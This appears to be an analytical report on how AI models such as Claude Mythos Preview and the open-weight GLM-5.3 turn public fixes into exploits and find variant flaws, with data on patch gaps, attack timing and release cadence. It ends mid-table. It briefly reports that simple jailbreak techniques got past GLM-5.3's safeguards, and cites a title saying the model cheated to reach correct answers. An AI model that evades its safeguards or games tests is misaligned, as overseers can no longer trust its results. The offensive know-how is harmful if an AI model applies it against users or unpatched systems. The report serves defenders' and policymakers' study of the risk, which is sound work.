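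A harness can remove many false alarms automatically by running the program. A standard tool detects memory errors as they happen, and Carlini and colleagues report that they had not yet seen a false alarm in FFmpeg with this check. AISLE's scanner never runs the code. Adding this step would make a cheap model's findings much more trustworthy, but the model would have to produce an input that triggers the flaw, which is harder than describing it. The check also doesn't help with flaws that cause no memory error, such as Botan's mistake about which certificates to trust.

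False alarms burden maintainers more than attackers. A maintainer has to take each report seriously, so a large number of wrong ones delays the repair of real flaws. An attacker can ignore doubtful findings and needs only one that works. A skilled attacker could check clearbluejar's 30 findings in a few days, while an unskilled one might not be able to tell which was real. Weak models that produce many false alarms therefore most help experts, who were already best able to find flaws without Mythos Preview.

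The number of findings to sort also depends on how much about the flaw is public. Someone who knows only that FreeBSD has a serious flaw has 35,000 files to search. An advisory that names the subsystem reduces this to about 50, and a patch usually identifies the function.

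## Firefox and the patch gap: what a public fix gives away

A fix is the strongest hint an outsider can get, because the change usually reveals both the mistake and its location. If the new version checks a length, the old one presumably did not. In 2008, David Brumley and colleagues described software that automated this comparison and produced inputs that attacked the unpatched program.

In an open-source project, the patch gap often begins before users can install the fix. Developers add the fix to the public source code, where anyone can read it, then test it for days or weeks and ship it in a later release. With closed-source software such as Windows, the fix normally becomes public with the update, and attackers have to work it out from the compiled programs.

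The patch gap used to matter less because attackers were slow. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) notes that a public exploit for Citrix Bleed, a 2023 flaw in networking equipment, took about two weeks to appear. It also cites a 2020 analysis by Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, in which 16 of 25 flaws took a month or more to exploit. Its other example is the WannaCry worm of 2017, which struck 59 days after Microsoft released a patch. That delay is a poor guide to how long it takes to develop an exploit from a patch, because WannaCry's makers used an exploit leaked from the NSA.

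### From patch to exploit in hours

Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic tested six models on 18 fixes to the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript, the programs embedded in web pages. Each model had three attempts per fix. The models received the changed lines, the component's name, Mozilla's severity rating, and the program before and after the change. They did not get the advisory, the maintainers' own test for the flaw, or internet access.

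A model first had to show that it could find and trigger the flaw by producing an input that crashed the old version but not the repaired one. Claude Mythos Preview managed this for 14 of the 18 fixes, the public Claude Opus 4.8 for 11 and the older Opus 4.5 for two. Mythos Preview produced its first input in about 12 minutes and 13 of the 14 within 40 minutes. When Xiao and colleagues gave the three best models 50 attempts per fix, Mythos Preview succeeded every time on seven fixes, and the other two models on one each.

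The models then had three attempts to turn each crash into an exploit that ran the attacker's code. Mythos Preview did this for eight of the 18 fixes, the first in just under an hour and all eight within about 12 hours. Opus 4.8 did it for two, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 for one each, and the remaining two models for none. The fixes were public for a median of 19 days before Mozilla released them to users, so an attacker with Mythos Preview could have had an exploit more than two weeks before most of these updates came out.

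As in Anthropic's earlier tests, Mythos Preview's lead was mainly in exploitation, so in June restricting it still kept a useful capability from people who read Mozilla's fixes. But an attacker needs only one exploit, and Opus 4.8 succeeded on one fix in nine. Fifteen of the 18 fixes shipped in a single release, Firefox 148. If Opus 4.8 had an independent one-in-nine chance on each, it would have about an 83 per cent chance of exploiting at least one, rising to 97 per cent with 30 fixes. Real fixes differ, and some flaws can't be exploited at all, but the more flaws defenders fix at once, the less it matters that an attacker's model is weaker. Anthropic had switched off its public models' safeguards for the test, so an ordinary user of Opus 4.8 would probably have achieved less.

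The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. The exploits worked on the JavaScript engine alone, so an attacker would also have needed a way past the browser's other protections. The times come from the fastest of each model's attempts. The models were also told that each change fixed a security flaw, and given the flaw's severity rating. Mozilla normally publishes that rating only with the release, and before then an attacker has to pick out the security fixes from many ordinary changes.

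Xiao and colleagues ran a similar test on 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. Each flaw could let someone with an ordinary account take full control of the machine. The models worked from what an attacker would have on the day of the patch: the compiled programs, Microsoft's advisory and a comparison that standard tools can generate. They had no source code. Mythos Preview triggered 18 of the flaws for about $2,200. It gained full control with eight of them for $15,700, or about $2,000 per exploit. Opus 4.8 triggered 15 and gained full control with none.

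Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14 and used at least one to gain full control. Administrators who use these ratings to decide which patches to install first may therefore fix some dangerous flaws last.

The study concludes that one person can now turn a month's patches into working exploits in an afternoon for a few thousand dollars. That overstates what the model did, since it failed to produce exploits for more than half of the fixes in each test and took about 12 hours on the Firefox fixes. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker must still find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection.

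### An open-weight model against six releases

In October, Epoch AI reported a test of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model released in August by the Chinese company Z.ai. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an attack in which a Firefox user only has to open a web page. The page reads a file from the user's computer and sends it to the attacker, who could use it to steal saved passwords. GLM-5.3 built a working version of the attack against all six Firefox releases that were current between 17 September and 26 October, using only information that was public when each release came out.

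Each attempt could last up to 48 hours, and the fastest success took 12. Attacking one release cost about $1,000 in computing. Ament and colleagues call the method reliable, but their summary omits the number of attempts, so readers can't calculate a success rate. They spent over $100,000 on the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment. A real attacker could avoid some of that expense because they wouldn't need to keep later information from the model, as the researchers did.

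This was a harder task than Anthropic's Firefox test because the target was the whole browser and nobody told GLM-5.3 which changes mattered. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* that Mozilla publishes security fixes in its source code as ordinary improvements, without details of the flaw. GLM-5.3 recognised the relevant changes and chose which flaws to use. Presenting a security fix as an ordinary improvement therefore no longer hides it from someone with a model that anyone can download.

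For the most recent releases, however, the public fixes were not enough. GLM-5.3 could gain some control over the browser with a flaw that Mozilla had just fixed, but it also needed a zero-day to reach the user's files. According to Cornelißen, it found the same zero-day by itself in every attempt. These results are therefore weaker evidence about what a fix gives away than the headline suggests, though they also strengthen the evidence that an open-weight model can find a useful flaw unaided. Epoch AI reported the zero-day to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October. It is not yet known whether the attack can be rebuilt against that version, but the researchers expect that to be considerably harder.

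GLM-5.3 also failed to produce a comparable attack on Chrome after using about $100,000 of computing. Ament and colleagues don't treat this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. Still, the successful result covers only Firefox, so it doesn't show that an attacker could turn every public fix into an attack with $1,000 and two days.

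None of the companies that host GLM-5.3 blocked the work, although the researchers had presented it as a security exercise. Blocking it would have had limited effect, because attackers can run the model on their own computers.

### What the records of attacks show

If attackers were already working this way on a large scale, the time between a fix and an attack should be shrinking. Three sets of records are relevant to this. CISA catalogues vulnerabilities that it has reliable evidence of attackers using, and Lbath and colleagues measured how soon after its CVE record each flaw entered the catalogue. Mandiant tracks the time from a patch to the first observed attack, and its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) draws on the company's own investigations of targeted attacks. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) uses the company's own list of exploited flaws.

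| Records | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CISA's catalogue | Median time from CVE record to listing, for flaws listed within 90 days | 2 to 5 days in every year from 2022 to 2026 |
| CISA's catalogue | Share of those flaws listed on or before the day of the record | 24 to 30% each year, no trend |
| Mandiant | Mean time from patch to first observed attack | 63 days in 2018–19, 5 in 2023, an estimated −7 in 2025 |
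| VulnCheck | Share of exploited flaws attacked on or before the day of the record | 23.6% in 2024, 29.0% in 2025, 23.4% in the first half of 2026 |
| VulnCheck | Median time from CVE record to VulnCheck's list | Down from 120 days to 80 |

Attackers appear to have become much faster in Mandiant's series but no faster in CISA's catalogue. Both can be right, partly because Mandiant's figure is a mean and the CISA figure is a median. If attackers exploit nine flaws five days after the patch and a tenth 115 days before it, the mean is −7 days but the median is five. A few more zero-days that go unnoticed for months can therefore push the mean below zero without any change in how quickly attackers use patches.

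That seems to be roughly what happened in 2025. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, links the negative figure to zero-days, particularly in routers and similar equipment at the edge of a network. Attackers who struck before a patch existed can't have learned from it. Kutscher also does not regard 2025 as a year in which AI directly caused breaches. The earlier fall, from 63 days to five, could reflect attackers working faster from patches, but it had already happened by 2023, before AI models were finding vulnerabilities in real software.

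CISA's two to five days and VulnCheck's 80 both run from the CVE record to a listing, but Lbath and colleagues counted only flaws that CISA listed within 90 days. Attackers also start using flaws that have been public for years. If nine flaws reach a list after 0, 0, 3, 5, 80, 200, 400, 900 and 2,000 days, the median is 80 days, but the median for the five listed within 90 days is three. The cut-off makes recent years comparable with earlier ones, but it excludes most of the slow cases. The number of CVE records more than doubled in 2026, so a larger share of the flaws available to attackers was new. That could explain why VulnCheck's figure fell from 120 to 80 days, even if attackers didn't speed up.

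CISA may also list a flaw days or months after the first attack, because it waits for evidence of exploitation.

The shares in the table are more useful for judging the patch gap. Mozilla publishes its advisories when it ships a release, so an attack built from a fix in the source code would come before the CVE record and look like a zero-day in these statistics. If many attackers were exploiting fixes before release, the share of flaws attacked on or before the day their CVE record is published should rise. It rose in 2025, according to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026), but fell back to about its 2024 level in the first half of 2026, as Anthropic was showing that such attacks had become quick to build.

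Attackers have not exploited flaws found with AI unusually often either. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) reports evidence of real attacks on 14 of 1,061 such flaws, or 1.3 per cent. Exploited flaws amounted to 1.4 per cent of all new CVE records in the same period. Public exploit code has not been appearing sooner, according to Lbath and colleagues. It appeared a median of five days after the CVE record in 2026, compared with one or two days in the years before.

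All of this evidence comes from before an open-weight model could do what GLM-5.3 did. Mandiant's figures stop at the end of 2025 and VulnCheck's in June 2026. The CISA figures cover flaws whose records appeared by mid-July, a month before Z.ai released the model. Together, these figures are good evidence that attackers had not widely adopted these methods by the summer, but they can't show whether attackers did so in the autumn. Lbath and colleagues also leave open the possibility that attackers are using AI in ways the catalogues don't capture.

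### How fast updates reach users

Mozilla has shortened the part of the patch gap that it controls by issuing small updates roughly weekly instead of monthly. *Firefox Security &amp; Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026) reports that Firefox has also followed a faster release cycle since September. The six versions that GLM-5.3 attacked came out over 40 days, about one a week. Chrome now updates weekly too.

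Simple arithmetic gives an idea of how much this helps. Suppose releases come every $R$ days, a fix becomes public at a random moment in between and ships in the next release, and an attacker needs $t$ days to build an exploit. If $t$ is no more than $R$, the average time during which the attacker has a working exploit and users have no update is

$$\frac{(R-t)^2}{2R}$$

| Time the attacker needs | Release every 28 days | Release every 7 days |
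|---|---|---|
| 14 days (about what Citrix Bleed took) | 3.5 days | none |
| 2 days (the limit in Epoch AI's test) | 12.1 days | 1.8 days |
| 1 hour (Mythos Preview's fastest Firefox exploit) | 14.0 days | 3.5 days |

When outsiders needed two weeks to do the work, withholding a model that could do it in an hour cut average exposure under monthly releases from 14 days to 3.5. Once anyone can do the work in two days with an open-weight model, withholding the faster one reduces average exposure by about two days, whereas moving from monthly to weekly releases reduces it by about ten. The benefit of withholding Mythos Preview is probably even smaller, because the one-hour figure covers only part of an attack on the browser and so understates how long a full attack would take.

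The formula also assumes that everyone installs the update immediately. If a user takes a week, the 1.8 days in the table become 8.5. Firefox is close to the best case, since it downloads updates automatically and needs only a restart. Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that manages updates for organisations, is also fairly quick. Xiao and colleagues report that the service typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90 per cent of a fleet's devices, and forces a restart on day 11.

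The wait is much longer elsewhere. Lbath and colleagues cite research showing that a patch for software on company computers could take more than six months to reach 90 per cent of machines. In another study they cite, even silent updates took 27 days to reach half of the vulnerable machines, compared with 41 days for manual updates. Verizon found that organisations had fully dealt with only 26 per cent of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025. CISA has responded with a directive that recommends patching the most dangerous flaws within as little as three days, according to VulnCheck.

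These delays also determine how much a restricted model helps defenders. Each flaw it helps them fix protects people who update, but gives attackers a clue for targeting those who don't. These clues are becoming more common. In November, OpenAI said its GPT-6 Cyber model had found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox, for which Mozilla had begun shipping updates (EconoTimes, *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says*, 2026). OpenAI also said the model had built 948 working exploits from 1,724 Linux kernel flaws it had reproduced. For flaws that already have a public fix, how quickly people update now matters more than who may use the strongest model, so restrictions matter more for flaws that nobody has announced.

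Makers can also try to publish less before the release. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, and publishing fixes at different times for flaws that an attacker could combine. This is difficult for a project with public source code, and it means fewer outsiders can check a fix before users depend on it. Mozilla already keeps its internal discussion of a flaw closed until most users have updated, but GLM-5.3 did not need that discussion. Braun and Kerschbaumer report that Mozilla has also begun to publish a separate advisory for each memory error its own staff find, instead of grouping them. This gives defenders a clearer list of flaws, but it also helps attackers who are looking for people who haven't updated.

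Faster releases don't help protect equipment that its owners can't readily update. Xiao and colleagues cite medical devices and industrial control systems, which may have fixed maintenance windows or depend on the manufacturer for new software. Cornelißen reports that Epoch AI is most worried about routers and phones, whose updates often take weeks or months. Owners of such equipment gain the most from anything that keeps exploits scarce, including restrictions on models. But a restriction protects them only until an open-weight model can write the exploit, and some of these machines will still be running the old software then.

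## Related flaws found after a disclosure

Installing an update protects users from the flaw it repairs, but the flaw's announcement can lead people to similar flaws that the update doesn't fix. Security researchers call the search for such flaws "variant analysis". A variant that nobody has fixed yet is a zero-day, so a public hint about an old flaw can help an attacker target even users who have installed every update.

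### How one flaw leads to another

Some variants come from an incomplete fix. Stone (2022), then at Google's zero-day research team, Project Zero, describes an Apple fix that checked whether a size was too large but not whether it was too small. Attackers then exploited the gap.

Other variants appear in copied or related code, where programmers repeated the mistake. Apple and Microsoft both built on font-handling code from Adobe. According to *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020* (Stone, 2021), a researcher reported a flaw in Microsoft's copy in November 2014, and attackers were using a very similar one in Apple's six years later.

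Programs that share no code can also contain the same kind of mistake. In 2018 the security company Snyk publicised a mistake in unpacking archives that it had found in many unrelated projects.

Stone (2022) describes a browser flaw that developers fixed completely in 2013, reintroduced in 2016 while reorganising the code, and fixed again in January 2022 after attackers had used it.

Incomplete fixes are fairly common. Lbath and colleagues cite a study in which about 7 per cent of 4,080 security fixes did not fully remove the flaw. At that rate, 1,000 fixes would leave about 70 flaws partly open, and each fix would show outsiders where to look.

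A known flaw narrows the search because people can look for further instances of that mistake rather than for any mistake. Such mistakes often recur because the same programmers relied on the same wrong assumption or copied the same code.

This also reduces the false alarms that spoiled many of the re-tests of Claude Mythos Preview's findings. If one function in 1,000 is flawed and a model flags 1 per cent of sound functions, only about one alarm in 11 is real. If a known flaw leads the searcher to a group where one function in 20 repeats the mistake, about five alarms in six are real. Even a poor model that flags two-thirds of sound functions would improve from one real alarm in 670 to one in 14. These figures are invented. The improvement would probably be smaller in practice, because the sound functions in such a group look much like the flawed ones and a weak model would confuse them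 more often.

### Shellshock

Bash is a program that carries out typed commands on most Linux machines, and in 2014 many web servers passed data to it. That September, Stéphane Chazelas discovered a flaw, about 25 years old, that let Bash run commands hidden in such data. He told Bash's maintainer, Chet Ramey, on 12 September, and the flaw, nicknamed Shellshock, became public with a fix on 24 September.

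On the same day Tavis Ormandy of Google pointed out that the fix was incomplete. By 26 September Florian Weimer of Red Hat, a Linux distributor, had found two memory errors in the part of Bash that interprets commands. On 27 September Michał Zalewski of Google announced further flaws in that part, and published the details of two on 1 October. The first flaw had gone unreported for 25 years, and its disclosure led researchers to five more within days.

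All three people who found these flaws were experts, but they already knew which program to search and which part of it. Zalewski used a fuzzer he had written, which anyone could download, so an attacker could have run the same search.

Weimer also proposed a broader repair on 25 September. It limited which outside data Bash would interpret as code, rather than correcting the mistakes one at a time. This blocked Zalewski's two flaws before he had published them. A defender can therefore sometimes stop a family of variants without finding each one.

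### Variants in real attacks

Attackers also exploit flaws related to old ones. Google's researchers counted how many of the zero-days that defenders had caught attackers using were variants of flaws already public. The figures for 2020 and early 2022 come from Stone, and those for all of 2022 come from Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023).

| Period | Zero-days found in attacks | Variants of known flaws | Of those, variants of flaws used in earlier attacks |
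|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 24 | 6 (25%) | 2 |
| 1 January to 15 June 2022 | 18 | at least 9 (50%) | 4 |
| All of 2022 | 41 | 17 (41%) | 8 |

With so few cases, the rise from 25 to 41 per cent could be due to chance. Google also suggests that defenders may have become better at recognising variants, or that makers' fixes may have become less thorough. Beer (2022), also at Project Zero, attributes the high share to attackers' habit of taking the easiest route.

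These counts are based on known attacks traced back to earlier disclosures, so they don't show how often a disclosure leads to a variant. Software makers disclose tens of thousands of flaws a year, and in 2022 defenders caught attackers using 17 variants. Most disclosures therefore lead to no known attack using a variant, though the count leaves out undetected attacks.

The variants also came to light much longer after the original flaws than with Shellshock. One Chrome flaw was discovered in an attack seven months after a researcher had reported a nearly identical one. A flaw in FreeType, a font library, was found almost six years after the original. But attackers may have had the variants long before defenders noticed them.

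### Why Big Sleep started with variants

When Google tested its AI agent Big Sleep on real software in 2024, it began with variant analysis, the search for flaws similar to a known one. Google Project Zero (2024) explains that this suited the models of the time better than an open-ended search because they could start from the concrete theory that "there is probably another similar one somewhere".

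The team gave the agent, which ran Gemini 1.5 Pro, recent changes to the SQLite database program and asked it to look for related problems. The agent found an exploitable memory error. SQLite's developers fixed the error in early October, on the day they received the report and before it reached an official release. The team then tried to find the same error with a fuzzer, but 150 hours of computing did not turn it up.

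The change given as a hint in the successful run was large and only distantly related to the flaw. Google Project Zero notes that human researchers often find flaws this way too, because understanding one problem in a program leads them to others. A hint can apparently help even when it isn't close to the flaw, perhaps because it gets the model to read one area carefully.

The team reported one success but didn't publish how many changes yielded no flaw or how many false alarms there were, so its success rate is unknown. It also thought a fuzzer built for the specific program would probably have done at least as well.

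Models have since come to depend much less on such help. According to Lbath and colleagues, the first agent to find real flaws without human intervention, and with mostly correct reports, appeared in about June 2025. An agent running the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 reached that level in April 2026, when Chrome confirmed flaws the agent had reported. By October 2026, Big Sleep had reported 87 flaws, 82 of which had fixes.

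Someone searching with a strong model might find a variant without knowing the original flaw, so knowing it now mainly saves them time and money. It probably helps people with cheaper models more, since they have less money to spend on false alarms and wasted runs.

### Copy Fail and its successors

The best-documented sequence of 2026 began with Copy Fail, a flaw in the Linux kernel that let anyone with an ordinary account take full control of a machine. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nine-Year-Old Zero-Day Flaw in Linux Kernel* (2026) reports that Taeyang Lee of the security company Theori found it with the company's AI tool, Xint Code, and told the kernel's security team on 23 March. The scan took about an hour, according to InfoQ's *Copy Fail and Dirty Frag* (2026). Theori published the flaw on 29 April.

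*Copy Fail and Its Descendants* (Rice, 2026) describes the flaws that followed, in which the kernel generally changed data in memory without checking whether that memory held a shared copy of a file. The table also includes the PHP flaw that became public two days after the PHP2Shell fixes.

| First disclosure | Related flaw | Days after the first disclosure | Finder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy Fail, 29 April | Dirty Frag, two flaws in the kernel's networking code | 0 or 1 (private report), 8 (public) | Hyunwoo Kim; Kuan-Ting Chen also reported it on day 1 |
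| Copy Fail, 29 April | Fragnesia, an old flaw that the Dirty Frag fix made exploitable | 14 | William Bowling of v12, a group that uses AI in its research |
| Copy Fail, 29 April | A way round the Dirty Frag fix | 16 | Not named |
| Copy Fail, 29 April | PinTheft, also in the networking code | Within about a month | Aaron Easu of v12 |
| PHP2Shell, 21 October | A third PHP flaw | 2 | Not named |

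Rice writes that AI helped with many of these finds but doesn't name a model for any of them, so readers can't tell whether the finders used restricted, public or open-weight models.

Dirty Frag was a separate mistake from Copy Fail, in related code, and Privacy Guides warned in *Two More Major Linux Vulnerabilities Discovered in the Same Class* (2026) that the Copy Fail patch did not protect against it. PinTheft is less closely related because it has a different cause, in which the kernel loses track of who owns a piece of memory, but it gives an attacker much the same power.

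Copy Fail may not have led anyone to Dirty Frag. Rice says that researchers began looking for similar flaws as soon as Copy Fail was public, but Kim reported two flaws, with patches, within about a day. Kim may have worked very fast or started earlier. The kernel team had been working on a fix for Copy Fail since March and gave the flaw a CVE number on 22 April, so some information may have been available before Theori's announcement. Chen reported Dirty Frag a day after Kim, which makes pure coincidence less likely. Copy Fail, its fix, or the arrival of better AI tools could have prompted both discoveries.

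Dirty Pipe, a Linux flaw from 2022, suggests that a public hint isn't always enough for people to find related flaws. InfoQ puts Copy Fail and Dirty Frag in the same broad class. Copy Fail had been in the kernel since 2017, so people who studied Dirty Pipe could in principle have found it, but nobody reported it for another four years. The next flaws came within days of Copy Fail, perhaps because searchers had better tools by then or because Copy Fail was a more useful clue.

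Repairing one variant can also expose another. The Dirty Frag fix made Fragnesia exploitable, and Stone reports that a second attempt to repair a Chrome flaw in 2020 created a new one. The Dirty Frag fix also ended the embargo early, which was due to last until 12 May. On 7 May the fix entered a public copy of the kernel's source code, and a developer published an exploit built from it. Rice describes this as breaking the embargo, but SiCk (2026) replies in *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag* that the exploit came from the public fix. iTnews reports in *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure* that the developer had not known about the embargo.

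The PHP flaw is weaker evidence that a disclosure led to a variant. Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP flags a third PHP2Shell flaw and skips the emergency fix* that PHP warned of the flaw on 23 October and that it can be exploited only with an unusual mix of settings and application code. Turning off one feature protects against both this flaw and one of the original flaws, so the two are probably related. But the finder could have reported it before the first fixes came out. PHP deferred the fix to its next routine release, which came out on 18 November and fixed seven critical flaws. Slashdot's *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (2026) expected the third flaw to be among them, but there is no indication that the others were variants.

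No study has measured, across many cases, how quickly people find related flaws after a disclosure. Lbath and colleagues measured the time from a disclosure to attacks on the same flaw, not to the discovery of related ones. Famous cases where one disclosure led to others are a poor substitute for such a study, because disclosures that lead to no related finds get no attention.

The missing figure matters because variants can lead to further variants. If each disclosed flaw leads people to an average of $r$ more, and each of those to $r$ more again, the expected number of further flaws per disclosure is

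$$r+r^2+r^3+\dots=\frac{r}{1-r}\qquad(r<1)$$

If each flaw, including those found later, leads to an average of $r$ more, 1,000 disclosures would lead to about 110 further flaws at $r=0.1$ and 1,000 at $r=0.5$. The five flaws found after Copy Fail would suggest a higher value, but the case is unrepresentative because nobody would have written about the sequence if it had stopped after one flaw.

### How much a restriction could stop

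Restricting a model does little to stop people from searching for variants of a flaw that is already public. Gemini 1.5 Pro, publicly available in 2024, managed such a search with a good harness, and public models are far stronger now.

A variant of a known flaw sometimes lets attackers reuse an old exploit, so they may also need less skill at writing exploits, where Mythos Preview had its clearest lead. Between 2018 and 2020, a single group attacked Internet Explorer with four similar flaws and used the same exploit method each time. Stone found that some of the 2020 exploits needed changes to only a line or two of code.

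Even so, a moderately skilled person with an AI tool won't necessarily find a new flaw. People published more than 300 collections of exploit code for Copy Fail, and Rice reports that over 85 per cent of those VulnCheck reviewed were copies or had only cosmetic changes, such as coloured text. The named finders of the later Linux flaws were security researchers. Neither fact shows that less skilled people tried to find variants and failed.

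Restricting a model can do more before the first flaw in a family is disclosed than after. An attacker who can't find that flaw has to wait until somebody publishes it, and by then defenders are searching the same code. Google reported in 2023 that finders seemed to be hitting the same flaws more often, partly because they read the same research and got similar ideas. An attacker's secret variant of a famous flaw is therefore likely to be found sooner than a zero-day in code that nobody is watching. But when organisations use a restricted model to find and fix thousands of flaws, their disclosures also give attackers thousands of starting points for finding related ones.

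Defenders can search for variants first, since the maker usually learns of a flaw before the public does. Stone recommends that makers use this time to identify the underlying mistake, look for it elsewhere and check that the proposed fix covers every route to it. If they succeed, attackers have to find an unrelated flaw. Makers don't necessarily need a restricted model for this, because the known flaw makes the search easier for them too.

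The maintainers had 12 days before Shellshock became public, 37 before Copy Fail and 71 before PHP2Shell. In each case somebody reported or announced a related flaw within two days of publication, so the maintainers had either missed it or not finished repairing it. These cases make defenders look worse than they are, because when maintainers find all the variants in time, no related flaw turns up afterward for anyone to notice.

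Searching longer for related flaws delays the first fix, and thorough repairs can be slow. Microsoft learned in September 2020 that its fix for a Windows printing flaw was incomplete, and released a fuller one in January 2021.

The maker's head start covers only its own code. When Microsoft repaired its font software, it could not repair Apple's version, and Apple had no obvious reason to study Microsoft's fix. Unless the first maker warns them privately, the owners of similar software learn about the flaw when attackers do.

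## GLM-5.3: how soon an open-weight model caught up

Restricting Claude Mythos Preview could delay attackers, but the length of the delay depends on when an open-weight model reached a similar level. The best candidate so far is GLM-5.3, the Chinese model that built working attacks on six Firefox releases.

### From announcement to download

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company considered the model so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it held back the weights for two weeks of testing. Selected security partners could use it in the meantime. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai then released all 320 billion parameters under a permissive licence.

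Z.ai also restricted its model, but only briefly. According to Baptista and Chen, the company argued that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools, not just the customers of a few closed-model companies.

GLM-5.3 was announced 129 days after Anthropic's partners got Mythos Preview, and its weights were released nearly five months after they got it. In May, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic had predicted that models at this level would be widely available within six to twelve months. GLM-5.3's weights were out less than four months after that prediction.

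### How close the match is

Anthropic itself published the most direct comparison, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). It states that models with abilities like Mythos Preview's "have now arrived". GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 12 per cent of 410 attempts on flaws in browser engines, and Mythos Preview did so in 14 per cent.

If both models made 410 attempts, GLM-5.3 succeeded about 49 times and Mythos Preview about 57, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from GLM-5.3 being about three percentage points ahead to about seven behind. The true uncertainty is larger, because repeated attempts on the same flaw tend to succeed or fail together. The test therefore can't rule out that Mythos Preview was still clearly better.

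Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has a commercial reason to call GLM-5.3 dangerous. Fasano and colleagues also report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time, but never past those of Claude models. The close match in exploitation is awkward for Anthropic too, however, because it means the head start it gave defenders was short.

Two government bodies support parts of the comparison. Lbath and colleagues report that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks and placed it about four months behind the American frontier. Japan's AI safety institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

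Z.ai's own figures suggest that GLM-5.3 had caught up with Anthropic's April model, Mythos Preview, but not with its June model, Mythos 5. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench, a benchmark that gives a model a Chrome flaw and its patch. Mythos 5 scored 78.0 per cent in Z.ai's comparison. CAISI had measured Mythos Preview at 57.2 per cent in July, using its own version of the benchmark.

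The evidence on finding flaws is more mixed. GLM-5.3 beat Mythos 5 on CyberGym by 84.5 per cent to 83.8, but that benchmark uses known flaws in prepared targets. Lbath and colleagues looked for systems that matched an expert's accuracy in finding flaws in real software that specialists had already audited for years. By early November only Mythos Preview had met that standard, with independent firms confirming 90.6 per cent of the 1,752 findings they assessed. GLM-5.3's zero-day in Firefox shows that an open-weight model can find a flaw in such code, but one success isn't enough to estimate its accuracy.

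GLM-5.3 was less reliable at whole attacks, in which a model has to break into one machine and work its way to others. The security company Irregular gave it 13 simulated attacks, and it completed three of them at least once. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that this was still Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. Irregular had seen the same progression in closed models, starting with one released in December 2025.

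### Kimi K3 and GPT-5.5

A month before GLM-5.3, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which was much further behind the strongest models. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI report that Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, against 24 per cent for GLM-5.2. It did not achieve full control, the ability to run code of the attacker's choice, on any of the 41 flaws, while the strongest models did so on about 20.

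Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench without completing a single exploit because the benchmark gives credit for intermediate steps, such as crashing the program or reading its memory. A model can therefore earn a substantial score without producing anything an attacker could use. GLM-5.3's score of 54.4 per cent does not by itself prove that it could complete exploits, but Anthropic's count of complete exploits and Epoch AI's Firefox attacks show that it could.

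Kimi K3 did better on a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders.

In late July, the evidence suggested that no open-weight model could build the exploits that set Mythos Preview apart, but that conclusion was out of date within weeks. Still, one company's success doesn't mean that every maker of open-weight models has caught up.

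Mythos Preview's lead over other closed models was shorter. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was publicly available, became the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI believes the recent gains were not limited to one family of models. AISI dates both models' jumps in ability to April.

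How close they were depends on the test. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) includes scores for several models:

| Model | ExploitBench | Difficult hacking puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (restricted) | 57.2% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5 (public) | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (public) | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 21.4% | 39.3% |

GPT-5.5 did slightly better than Mythos Preview on the puzzles, which use deliberately flawed programs to train and test hackers, but much worse at building exploits for Chrome. This fits Epoch AI's finding that Mythos Preview was further ahead of the trend in exploitation than GPT-5.5 was.

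A company that withholds a model can't stop a competitor from releasing a similar one. But CAISI tested the closed models with their system-level safeguards switched off, so public access to GPT-5.5 gave attackers less capability than CAISI measured.

### What the lag estimates measure

Published estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones on cyber tasks range from 4 to 14 months, mainly because they measure the time between different events.

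| Source | From | To | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
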